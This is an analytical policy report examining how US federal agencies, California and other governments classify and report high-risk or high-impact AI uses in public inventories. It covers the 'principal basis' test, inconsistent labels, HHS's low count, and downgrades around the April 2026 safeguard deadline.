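Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" language does not make much sense technically. High-impact AI is usually part of a larger system in which software informs a person, and it "can be really hard to tell" whether the software is a principal basis for what the person does. She thinks it is much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. She also thinks the current wording may confuse some officials and give a loophole to others who do not want their systems covered. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the 2025 inventory for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow".

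Friedler's objection also applies to the 2024 definitions, which contain the same phrase. The objection was weaker then because an agency had to presume a listed use was risky if the AI significantly influenced the outcome.

The argument for a narrow test is that it lets agencies concentrate on the systems that play the largest part in decisions. Friedler's line is easier to draw partly because so many systems fall on one side of it. A program that transcribes an interview, a search tool that finds the right file and software that fills in a form are all part of the process that leads to a decision. If each of them needed an impact assessment, an independent review and continuous monitoring, agencies would have less time to examine a model that scores prisoners or diagnoses patients. Some commenters on the 2023 draft already feared that its definitions would cover harmless uses. In M-25-21,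 OMB tells agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to the expected risk.

Excessive caution also has drawbacks. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, argues that agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Starr writes that many employees do nothing because trying a new tool exposes them to accusations of misusing AI, while others get the benefits of faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and some applicants take another job in the meantime. However, Starr does not show how much of this delay comes from the high-impact label, which requires safeguards but does not forbid a tool.

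Agencies can use a narrow test to direct effort to the right places only if they know where AI most influences decisions, and that influence depends on how much people defer to it. OMB defined automation bias in M-24-10 as people's tendency to favor a computer's suggestions and ignore contrary information, but it did not define the term in M-25-21.

An agency could measure how much a system's scores affect staff decisions by hiding the scores from staff in a sample of cases and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who see them. But the rules require testing and monitoring only when a system is labeled high-impact, so an agency that decides at the outset that its staff exercise independent judgment may never collect the evidence that would prove it wrong. This is a stronger objection to the present rules than their vague wording, since "significantly influence" is vague too.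 The 2024 rules at least required an agency to assess the risks of a listed system before exempting it.

### The reasons agencies gave

In the 2025 inventory, agencies labeled 110 uses "presumed high-impact but determined not." They had to explain these decisions and gave a justification for 109. Das and colleagues read all 109 justifications and found only 69 distinct texts. The researchers suggest that many agencies may have assessed broad types of use rather than individual ones.

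Most of the repetition comes from the Justice Department, which gave the same justification for all 32 of its entries, that the use "does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" for decisions of the kind OMB defines. The other 77 justifications include at least 68 different texts. The suggestion that agencies assessed whole types of use at once therefore fits the Justice Department much better than the rest of the government, although a unique justification may still explain very little.

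Das and colleagues identified four kinds of reasoning. In one, the Justice Department recites the definition, stating its conclusion without giving a reason. One of its entries is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for looking up people's records. The department described the tool's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025, but labeled it rights-impacting in 2024 and exempted it with the standard sentence in 2025. The exemption meant the department no longer had to answer a question about an impact assessment that it had left blank in 2024.

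OMB requires a public summary of each determination and its justification, and one sentence repeated 32 times hardly provides that. The repetition does not prove that any of the 32 labels is wrong, though. OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and the department may keep fuller records that OMB can request.

Other agencies pointed to the people who use the output. The Department of Homeland Security wrote of one tool that its results "can only be utilized for investigative leads" and cannot determine any enforcement action. The department did not explain how analysts weigh a match. Its argument may hold for an arrest, but a lead can also prompt the department to investigate someone, and the department did not say whether the match was a principal basis for that decision.

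A third approach was to describe the use more narrowly. Customs and Border Protection justified its label for facial matching at airline check-in by calling the matching "an option for travelers, not a requirement". Being able to refuse has little to do with the test, because the match could still be a principal basis for what happens next to a traveler who accepts.

Finally, some agencies put off the decision. Several Energy Department entries have the justification "In development stage and impact has not been determined". This contradicts their label, which is for uses that an agency has determined are *not* high-impact. Uses in development aren't exempt either, because OMB's presumption covers expected uses as well as current ones. The harm is small for now, since agencies only have to answer the safeguard questions for deployed uses, but the label could easily remain after deployment.

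### Similar systems with different labels

Agencies have not always applied the test consistently. Das and colleagues found cases where the same output, used for the same purpose, got different labels.

PATTERN is a tool that scores how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend. The Justice Department listed it twice in 2024, both times as rights-impacting, and twice again in 2025. Both 2025 entries give recidivism risk scores as the output, but the Office of Justice Programs labeled its entry high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. One would expect the reverse, since the Bureau of Prisons runs the prisons and the Office of Justice Programs mainly funds grants and research. Determinations about recidivism are also on OMB's list. Still, the different labels are not necessarily a mistake, because two offices can use the same score differently.

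In the other case, VA listed two entries for Vivid ultrasound scanners, one for the Vivid iq and one for the Vivid E80, E90 and E95. VA labeled both rights- and safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it reported the same output for both but labeled only the Vivid iq high-impact. VA gave no explanation in either entry.

VA's clinicians may rely on the scanners in different ways, or different employees may have filled in the two entries and read the test differently. The difference in labels is harder to justify here than for PATTERN, because one department reported both entries and OMB's list includes the medical functions of devices. Readers can't tell from the inventory which label is wrong, if either is.

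### The personnel office's reading of the test

On August 27, 2026, OPM gave agencies a much more detailed interpretation of "principal basis" than OMB had. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from OPM's director to the heads of departments and agencies, considers four kinds of AI generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions;
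- supporting the evaluation of applicants, for example by screening and summarizing résumés;
- checking files for missing documents and errors before a final job offer;
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

Support for evaluating applicants is the controversial item, because screening before employment is on OMB's list.

Kupor takes "basis" to mean justification. OPM holds that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Kupor adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, because the official's own review must justify the decision without relying on the AI. If officials in practice approve whatever the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

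This is more useful than the bare phrase because it gives an agency something to check. An appendix applies it to tools that rate, rank or score applicants. In OPM's view, such a tool is typically not high-impact if an official reviews and certifies the results, can justify them from the underlying record and would reach the same result from the source documents. Each score must also be traceable to the applicant's own answers and to the agency's adopted scoring plan. If nobody can trace or review how the AI arrived at a score, the use is high-impact.

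These conditions are hard to meet while still saving time, which is the reason for buying a ranking tool. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. If an official reads every application closely enough to confirm the ranking, the tool meets the conditions but saves little time. If the official reads only the top 20, the tool saves a lot of time, but nobody has independently judged the other 380 applicants, and the score looks very much like a principal basis for rejecting them.

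Kupor asks for particular care when AI recommends against an applicant, but does not discuss people who rank too low for anyone to read their application. The conditions also allow an official to review how a score was produced "in summary form", and allow an agency to establish a résumé-screening tool's accuracy by checking a sample. An agency could plausibly save most of the review time and still decide that its tool is not high-impact.

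In an interview for FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but called the treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example" of what worried him. AI can summarize candidates and make recommendations that strongly influence who gets the job, without any of the minimum safeguards. He noted that a number of agencies had already reasoned this way in their inventories. The health department is one of them.

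Kupor presents the memo's assessments as OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and not as official OMB determinations. M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict, and each agency remains responsible for its own labels. Hiring tools that are not high-impact are still subject to other requirements. For instance, agencies must verify before deployment and periodically afterward that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, and that applicants can still ask for reconsideration if an agency finds them ineligible.

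Kupor also expects better explanations than many of those in the 2025 inventory. The memo includes model wording for rebutting the presumption, with a blank for the specific facts of the agency's workflow that show why the AI is not a principal basis. The Justice Department's standard sentence contains no such facts. The model wording also commits the agency to revisiting its decision if tests or audits show that officials' review does not work as documented. But M-25-21 does not require agencies to test that review for uses they have labeled not high-impact.

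## Agencies and governments that report little or no high-risk AI

If agencies interpret "principal basis" differently, the shares of their AI uses that they classify as high-impact should differ too. In 2025, those shares ranged from zero to more than half of an agency's entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register rebuilt from OMB's machine-readable file in August 2026, lists 12 agencies with at least one high-impact use.

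| Agency | High-impact | All entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 58.6% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36.3% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23.1% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 8.5% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27.3% |
| National Credit Union Administration | 5 | 6 | 83.3% |
| Agriculture | 4 | 162 | 2.5% |
| Treasury | 4 | 129 | 3.1% |
| State | 3 | 60 | 5.0% |
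| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2 | 29 | 6.9% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

The counts appear sound. AI Analytics and Brookings both arrive at 445 high-impact uses out of 3,611 government-wide, and FedScoop reported matching shares for Veterans Affairs (VA), Justice and Homeland Security. In February 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a lower figure for VA of 174 high-impact tools in development or in operation. The difference from 215 probably comes from which stages the newspaper counted or from later changes to VA's list.

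At least 27 of the 41 agencies in the file flagged no uses as high-impact. The 12 agencies in the table account for 443 of the 445 high-impact uses, and the remaining two can belong to at most two other agencies. VA, Justice and Homeland Security together account for 384, or 86% of the total.

An agency that flags no high-impact uses may or may not be claiming that it has none. According to the Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory*, the department currently has no high-impact uses, a claim that one counterexample would refute. The Commerce Department left the high-impact category out of the inventory it posted, so it made no claim that anyone could check. Agencies that list only common commercial tools, such as the US International Trade Commission, make the claim indirectly. OMB requires a separate entry for any high-impact use, so an agency without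 such entries implies that none of its staff use Copilot in a high-impact way.

### The health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the largest AI inventory in the government but flagged only two uses as high-impact. The department pays for care through Medicare and Medicaid, regulates drugs and looks after children who cross the border without their parents. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings was surprised by the low count because OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers human health and safety. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, she said the department has "a category in high-impact built for them".

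HHS flagged few uses under the old rules too. In 2024 it labeled four as rights- or safety-impacting, and in 2025 it marked none of those four as high-impact.

Two of them process documents for the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied and separated children. One is ACF Horizons, an AI agent that the office uses in its work with the software company Palantir. A legal settlement requires Customs and Border Protection to send the office certain details about any parent or guardian it separates from a child. The details arrive as free text and are sometimes incomplete, and the office used to track them by hand and inconsistently. The AI extracts them and checks whether any are missing, so staff can follow up sooner.

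HHS labeled this use safety-impacting in 2024 and "presumed high-impact but determined not" in 2025. It reasoned that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that the outputs are not a principal basis for any decision of the kind OMB defines. That argument is good if staff read the original notice before they act, but much weaker if they work from the extracted fields. The AI could wrongly mark a notice as complete, and then nobody would ask for the missing detail, which might be the one needed to find the parent. HHS did not explain whether its staff read the original notices.

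The other tool handles "notices of concern", forms that report worries about the safety of children who have left the office's care. The office receives hundreds a day and doesn't have enough people to review them. In 2024 HHS listed a use called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", in which AI would review the forms and recommend which ones to deal with first. In 2025 HHS listed no use with that title, but it listed a very similar one, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", in which AI extracts data and checks that the forms are complete. HHS no longer mentions prioritization. It again decided that the use was presumed high-impact but did not qualify, for nearly the same reason.

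FedScoop could not establish whether the two entries describe the same use. If they do, HHS may have dropped the prioritization, which would justify a lower label. But if the AI still suggests an order and HHS only stopped mentioning it, the tool is a triage system, and a report of abuse that it ranks too low will wait longer for a person to read it.

The other two uses from 2024 belong to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which awards scholarships to future nurses and other health workers. In "Scholarship Insight", generative AI would read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". In "Site Application Analysis", AI would review the documents used to decide which sites may employ members of these programs. Both are still in pre-deployment. HHS did not list either as presumed high-impact, so it did not have to publish a reason.

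Of the four, the essay scorer is the hardest to reconcile with its label. OMB's definition covers access to education and to government programs, and a first score could easily determine which applicants stay in contention. The label could still be right if staff will score every essay themselves without seeing the AI's result. HHS has not published anything saying they will, and the phrase "first cut" suggests they won't.

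The two uses that HHS flagged in 2025 both verify identities. One checks that an adult who applies to care for an unaccompanied child is the same person at every stage of vetting. The other is iVeri-Fi, a tool that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services is testing. HHS listed both as pre-deployment, although it also wrote that a contractor began using iVeri-Fi in 2024. Because neither is listed as deployed, HHS did not have to answer the inventory's safeguard questions for any of its 447 entries.

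HHS decided that another 13 uses were presumed high-impact but did not qualify. Even if it was wrong about all 13, it would have only 15 high-impact uses, or 3.4% of its inventory. Any large number of mistakes would have to be among the other 432 entries, whose classification HHS did not have to explain.

FedScoop cautioned that the inventory does not establish whether HHS is misclassifying anything. HHS did not respond to several requests for comment, including detailed questions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the "margin of error" for tools that affect separated children is "extremely low". He questioned whether HHS's use of "principal basis" was a faithful reading of the definition or an opportunistic one. HHS's published justifications, at about two sentences each, are too short to show which.

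### NASA

NASA flagged only one of its 425 uses as high-impact but, unlike HHS, explained why so few. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI remains in research rather than operation because safety standards for human spaceflight are extremely strict. She said NASA had completed an impact assessment for every use and found that the three it had initially identified as potentially high-impact did not meet the criteria.

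This explanation is plausible. NASA's inventory grew mainly because the agency began to list research projects, and an algorithm that sorts galaxies in an experiment does not affect anyone's rights or safety.

A use is not low-impact just because it is in development. The Energy Department also runs large research programs, and it flagged 29 of its 340 uses as high-impact. An agency can therefore do a lot of research and still find high-impact uses, although Energy's higher share does not show that NASA is wrong, because Energy's work involves different hazards.

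NASA also has some AI in operation. Das and colleagues note that it listed the Perseverance rover's navigation software as "In production" in the 2024 inventory. The rover cannot injure anyone on Mars, but OMB's definition also includes strategic assets such as valuable property, and the software's output directly controls where an expensive vehicle drives. An auditor looking for mistakes in NASA's labels would do better to start with operational systems like this one than with the hundreds of research projects.

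If NASA completed an impact assessment for every entry, it did far more than OMB requires, and it could support its explanation by publishing a sample of those assessments.

### How much a low share proves

One way to judge the health department's count of two high-impact uses is to compare it with the number it would have if it flagged uses at the same rate as other agencies. That number depends heavily on which agencies are included.

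| Agencies included | High-impact share | Implied number at HHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agencies | 12.3% | 55 |
| All except VA | 7.1% | 32 |
| All except VA, Justice and Homeland Security | 2.3% | 10 |

HHS's share is well below all three figures, but none of them is a good estimate of its true share, because agencies do different work. Across the file, 130 of the 285 law enforcement entries (46%) are high-impact, compared with 9.5% of all other entries. An agency with many law enforcement tools will have a high share even if it applies the test exactly as HHS does.

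How agencies divide their systems into entries also affects the shares. VA lists ultrasound scanner models separately, so one decision about scanners can add several high-impact entries. The National Credit Union Administration has the highest share in the table, but only six entries.

Comparing similar kinds of work is fairer than comparing overall shares. Brookings counted 166 VA uses and 89 HHS uses that support health and medical services. VA must have labeled at least 14 of its health uses high-impact, even if it gave all 201 of its other entries that label, and the real number is probably much higher. HHS seems to have labeled none of its 89 high-impact, since both of its high-impact uses check identities. This difference is more suspicious than the one in overall shares, but it has an innocent explanation. VA runs hospitals, where software helps doctors read scans, while HHS mostly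 funds, regulates and studies care that other organizations provide.

Showing that HHS had misclassified a use would require evidence about that particular use. The best evidence would be records of how staff work with the AI, such as written procedures, training materials and logs. Logs could show whether employees open the notices of concern in an order that the AI suggests. The agency's scoring instructions would show whether anyone reads a scholarship essay that the AI has scored poorly.

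Contradictory labels within the inventory, like those for the prison tool PATTERN, are weaker evidence, because two offices may use the same tool differently.

Researchers could also test a whole agency's labels by drawing 200 entries from HHS and 200 from other agencies, matched by purpose and stage, removing the agencies' names and asking independent reviewers to label them all. Suppose the reviewers called 12 entries in each group high-impact, while HHS had flagged one of its own and the other agencies had flagged 11 of theirs. The difference in missions could not explain that result, because the reviewers found the same number in both groups. HHS would have been applying a stricter test than the other agencies for what counts as high-impact.

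The reviewers would still depend on what agencies chose to write. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". Nobody could reliably label an entry like that without asking the FBI what the text is for.

### California's correction

Outside evidence of this kind was available in California from the start. A 2023 state law requires the California Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The law defines an automated decision system as software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment. A system is high-risk if the decision it assists or replaces has a "legal or similarly significant effect", including on someone's access to housing,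 education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

This test is broader than the federal one because a system only has to *assist* a decision, not be a principal basis for it. It is close to the test Sorelle Friedler favored, which is only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (January 2025), 198 of 204 agencies responded in the first year and none reported a high-risk system.

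CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers state government, identified two obvious candidates for the high-risk label. The corrections department scored most prisoners' risk of reoffending, using tools that included the commercial system COMPAS. The Employment Development Department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud. Over the 2020 holidays, it paused benefits for 1.1 million people based on those scores, and a state analysis later found that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. In 2025 the department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, because it keeps its fraud detection confidential.

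The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that each agency decides which of its systems the law covers, and that his department knows only what the agencies tell it. CalMatters also noted that legislative staff had estimated the cost of a bill that would have required agencies to assess the risks of similar systems. The estimate was hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to understand if the state had no such systems. Porat could not fully explain the discrepancy, but suggested that the analyses might have included systems that agencies were only considering.

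The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), listed six systems in use.

| System | Agency | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs and recommends a rehabilitation plan |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release |
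| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends sanctions for parole violations and whether to end a person's parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

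Two more were not in use. The cannabis regulator was developing an AI tool to spot packaging that appeals to children, and one university campus had tried a customized chatbot for screening job applicants and dropped it.

COMPAS is the clearest case of a wrong answer. California had used it for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), and the legal definition was the same in both years, so the corrections department's second answer contradicts its first. The federal cases described so far are less clear because OMB's definition changed between 2024 and 2025, and agencies could point to the new wording.

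It also shows that a broad definition is not enough. Friedler's criterion may be easier to apply than "principal basis", but an agency can ignore even an easy criterion if nobody checks its classifications.

KPBS reports that the technology department found more systems the second time because it examined the answers more thoroughly, meeting with agencies to question them about their systems. In its own report, however, the department describes interviewing only the agencies that had declared a high-risk system. Staff asked them whether the automated features were switched on, whom they affected, in which areas, and whether the output led directly to a decision or fed into a longer review. Ten agencies declared a high-risk system at first, and 165 declared none.

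As described, the interviews could remove a system from the inventory but could not find one that an agency had left out. Agencies may have declared more systems because the department sent detailed instructions and let them file late additions, or because of the press coverage in 2025.

The interviews did uncover over-reporting. Six of the ten agencies withdrew all the systems they had declared, seven in total, and the technology department agreed with each withdrawal. Most of the published reasons are specific and convincing. The California Science Center had switched off the automated features of its security system, and the transportation department used two tools for general research that did not affect any individual. The Department of Rehabilitation's reason is less clear. It said that its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" system only compiles data, and the law excludes such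 systems.

California's broader wording matters most for the fraud software. Employees use its scores to help decide whether to ask a claimant for more information, and a person reviews all of its output. A federal official could argue that the score is not a principal basis for denying benefits, but California's law covers software that assists the decision, which this clearly does.

The California Static Risk Assessment would probably be high-impact under either test. A prisoner with the top score of 5 cannot enter the state's community reentry programs and faces stricter supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so someone who wants to appeal has to write to the county that reported the criminal record.

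The 2026 inventory may still be incomplete. The law does not cover courts, local governments or the University of California, and agencies can read it narrowly. The technology department describes tax systems as outside the law's six areas of impact, although the law introduces those areas with "including". The unemployment and cannabis agencies each reported a system outside those six areas.

### Registers that do not ask about risk

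A pattern like the health department's would not be visible in most national AI registers, because they do not collect information about risk. Das and Guha cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three required agencies to report their AI use to a central list, and another ten had voluntary lists.

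Das and Guha compared the questions behind 8,368 records from 17 registers and similar lists. They grouped the questions into 23 topics and checked which topics each register covered. All the registers named the system and the organization responsible for it, and most described what the system does. Few covered the topics that matter for classifying risk.

| Topic | Countries whose register asks about it |
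| --- | --- |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Evaluation by outsiders | France, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| A way to appeal | United States |

A country that reports no high-risk AI in its register may therefore still use a lot of it. The US inventory has attracted more criticism than most partly because agencies answer more questions for it, which gives critics more to examine.

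The US also leaves more of its questions unanswered than any other country in the study. Its inventory covers 21 of the 23 topics, but agencies filled in only 54.9% of the fields on average. Argentina's register covers five topics and Singapore's eight, and both were complete. Some of the US blanks may be legitimate, since agencies must answer the safeguard questions for only a small minority of entries.

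Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all of them. Only 42 of the government's more than 200 organizations appear in the register. About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public, which could make them seem low-risk.

The border agency's Fuzzy Search is a reason to doubt that. Only officials use it, but it ranks possible matches and flags travelers as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The agency says little about how officers review the flags, so it is unclear whether an officer must stop a flagged traveler or may ignore the flag.

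Canada assesses risk through a separate process. Since 2019, its federal agencies have had to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems and publish the results. In their study of the register, Das and colleagues found few signs of completed assessments. They also cite a separate project that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may not have needed an assessment, so this figure does not measure compliance.

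At least one well-known tool, Chinook, does not appear in Canada's register under its own name. The immigration department uses it to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. The department may have left it out deliberately, listed it under another name or decided that it does not count as AI. Canada plans to replace the register with a second version by the end of 2026.

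## How systems are moved out of the high-risk category

An agency's high-impact count also depends on what the agency does after it first labels a system. The agency can end most of its duties for a high-impact system by changing the system's label or life-cycle stage, or by retiring or deleting its entry.

### The three exits

The exits differ in what happens to the safeguards and in how much the agency has to publish.

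| Change | Safeguards afterward | What the agency must publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | Not required | A justification |
| High-impact to "not high-impact" | Not required | Nothing |
| Deployed to pilot | Required only where practicable, if the pilot meets OMB's conditions | No answers about safeguards |
| Deployed to pre-deployment | Testing and an impact assessment due before the system goes live again | No answers about safeguards |
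| Any stage to retired | None, because the agency has stopped using the AI | The entry, once more |
| Deletion of the entry | Unchanged if the agency still uses the AI | Nothing |

Changing a system's label is the only way out of the high-risk category that lawfully leaves the system fully deployed without the safeguards. The other ways can be signs that agencies are following the rules. In M-25-21, OMB orders agencies to "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that lacks the safeguards, and an agency that did so would then list the system as retired or back in development. But an agency could also change the stage on the form and leave the software running, and the entry would look the same.

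The pilot exemption is particularly easy to stretch, because OMB sets no maximum for a pilot's size or duration. The 2025 form has no field for a pilot's size, its end date or the Chief AI Officer's certification. It has a field for the start date, but the same field is used for the date a deployed system became operational. Pilots are also common enough that another one is unlikely to attract attention. Brookings found that nearly 60% of all uses with a known stage were either pilots or in pre-deployment.

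### How many labels changed between 2024 and 2025

Two research groups have compared the labels that agencies gave the same uses in both years. Brookings matched uses by agency and name, and its matches include 207 that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. Agencies kept 175 of these (85%) in the high-impact category and downgraded the other 32, nine of which were Justice Department law enforcement tools. One of the downgraded uses is machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Because this tool ranks cases, its label depends heavily on whether an official considers the decision about what to read first or only the decisions that follow.

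A match by name misses uses that agencies have renamed, such as the health department's tool for notices of concern. Das and colleagues tried to catch these too. Within each agency, they first linked entries with the same title. They used bureau names to tell repeated titles apart, and accepted long titles that an agency had only extended. This gave 1,162 links. They then scored every remaining pair for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1:

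S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

The title score is itself a weighted average of the similarity of the two letter sequences (45%), the shared words as a fraction of all distinct words in both titles (35%), and the shared words as a fraction of the words in the shorter title (20%). An algorithm used the overall scores to match each entry with at most one other, and the first author read the most promising pairs.

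For example, "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" share two of their six distinct words, and each title has four words, so the two word measures are 1/3 and 1/2. Their letter sequences have a similarity of about 0.65, which gives a title score of 0.51. The descriptions had little in common, and the overall score was 0.48, the minimum for review. The reviewer rejected that pair but accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored only slightly higher, at 0.51. The score only determined which pairs a person looked at. The reviewer accepted 170 of 186 pairs, which brought the total to 1,332, so about one link in eight depends on one person's judgment.

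The columns below show how agencies labeled these uses in 2025.

| Label in 2024 | High-impact | Presumed but determined not | Not high-impact | Blank | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rights-impacting | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 102 |
| Safety-impacting | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Both | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 153 |
| Neither | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 | 1,045 |
| Blank or other | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

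Of the 272 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 228 (84%) stayed in the high-impact category. Agencies downgraded the other 44, moving 16 to "presumed high-impact but determined not" and 28 to "not high-impact".

Das and colleagues probably found more downgrades than Brookings mainly because they matched more uses. Their data contain 65 more flagged uses and 12 more downgrades. If they matched every use that Brookings did, agencies downgraded 18% of the additional uses, compared with 15% in Brookings' data. The two studies therefore found similar downgrade rates.

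Neither study can track a use that has no recognizable entry in the second year. Das and colleagues matched 272 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024, leaving 79 unmatched, nearly twice the number of known downgrades. Agencies may have renamed these uses beyond recognition, split them, withheld them or dropped them without listing them as retired.

Agencies upgraded 13 uses from "neither" to high-impact. Another eight had no valid label in 2024 before becoming high-impact, so it is unclear whether they were upgraded. Brookings found eight upgrades, including uses related to health care billing and diagnosis. Both studies found between three and four downgrades for every upgrade.

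This imbalance could mean that agencies relabel systems to avoid work, but it could also reflect OMB's 2025 decision to narrow its presumption of risk. The counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The government's high-impact total rose despite the downgrades. Among uses matched between the 2024 and 2025 files, the number in the high-risk category fell from 272 to 249. The other 196 high-impact entries in the 2025 file have no match in 2024 and may be new systems or old ones under new names.

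### Why the largest change needs the least explanation

Agencies must explain moving a use to "presumed high-impact but determined not", but they can move it directly to "not high-impact" without explanation. Das and colleagues found no stated reason for 18 of the 28 uses that moved directly to "not high-impact", including all of those from Veterans Affairs (VA). Agencies volunteered a reason for the other ten.

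An agency can remove a system's high-risk label without explaining why, unless it accepts that the system's use is on OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-risk. OMB does not require an explanation for the change of label itself. The 2025 form records a use's current label but not the previous year's, so an agency fills it in the same way for a system it flagged in 2024 as for one it has never flagged.

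The "presumed high-impact but determined not" label therefore does not reliably identify downgrades. Of the 61 matched uses with that label in 2025, agencies had flagged only 16 the year before. They had labeled 44 of the others "neither" in 2024, when they were not asked to explain that choice in the inventory. The public got more information about those 44 uses under the new label.

LexisNexis Accurint, the records search service that the Justice Department downgraded using its standard sentence, is one of the 16. If the department had chosen "not high-impact", it could have left out even that sentence. The entry contains no sign that the tool had changed.

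The Department of Justice may still have been right to downgrade Accurint. The department explained on its 2024 inventory page that it had applied OMB's presumptions when choosing labels and would keep reassessing them. Accurint's first label may have come from the presumption, without anyone finding that its search results were a principal basis for a decision. In that case, the 2025 label would correct an overly cautious one. But if investigators choose whom to pursue largely based on Accurint's results, the department has exempted a high-impact tool from the safeguards. A sentence about how investigators check the results would have helped readers judge which is more likely.

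The two studies give different impressions of how well agencies explained their downgrades. Brookings reports that in more than half of its cases, the agency's rationale was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Das and colleagues report that most of their cases had no reason or only a template sentence. The impressions differ partly because some downgrades, such as those with the Justice Department's standard sentence, fit both descriptions.

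### Changes of stage and retirements

Das and colleagues also tracked life-cycle stages for all matched uses together, but not for the risky ones separately. Of the 584 uses deployed in 2024, 450 were still deployed a year later, 80 had been retired, 16 were back in pre-deployment and 5 were pilots. The other 33 had a blank or unrecognizable stage. Retirement was almost four times as common as a return to an earlier stage.

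Agencies retired 24% of the uses that were in pre-deployment in 2024 (128 of 543), compared with 14% of the deployed ones. The higher rate looks like ordinary project failure, since an agency has little to gain from retiring an unfinished project to avoid safeguards.

These figures are weak evidence about evasion anyway, because agencies submitted their 2025 inventories months before the deadline to stop using noncompliant systems. The changes they made around that deadline are more informative.

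### Relabeling around the April 2026 deadline

The safeguards were due on April 3, 2026, and OMB required agencies to update their inventories, as appropriate, to reflect this. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and described what had changed in the inventories posted around the deadline. Several agencies listed fewer deployed high-impact uses than before.

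The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled an AI-powered records management system from high-impact to not high-impact on April 7, four days after the deadline, according to the file dates on its inventory page. This was probably a correction, because records management is not on OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact, and software that files documents rarely determines what happens to anyone. An agency spokesperson also said that EPA was reviewing the risk level of its existing uses. However, the agency had a year to do this review, and it relabeled the system only when the high-impact label began to have consequences.

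The Energy Department made the same change to two entries from Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom AI assistants. FedScoop describes them as the department's two deployed high-impact uses. Without them, Energy would have no uses left that required it to answer the safeguard questions. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

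The new label for Copilot for Microsoft 365 also looks like a correction. Most agencies report Copilot only as a common commercial tool, and using it to draft a memo does not make its output a principal basis for any decision. The laboratory may have flagged it as high-risk because employees could use it for something serious. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because its risk depends on what the laboratory's staff build with it. The new label would be right for an assistant that answers questions about travel policy, but might not be for one that screens job applicants. A single label for either product fits poorly with rules that classify specific uses.

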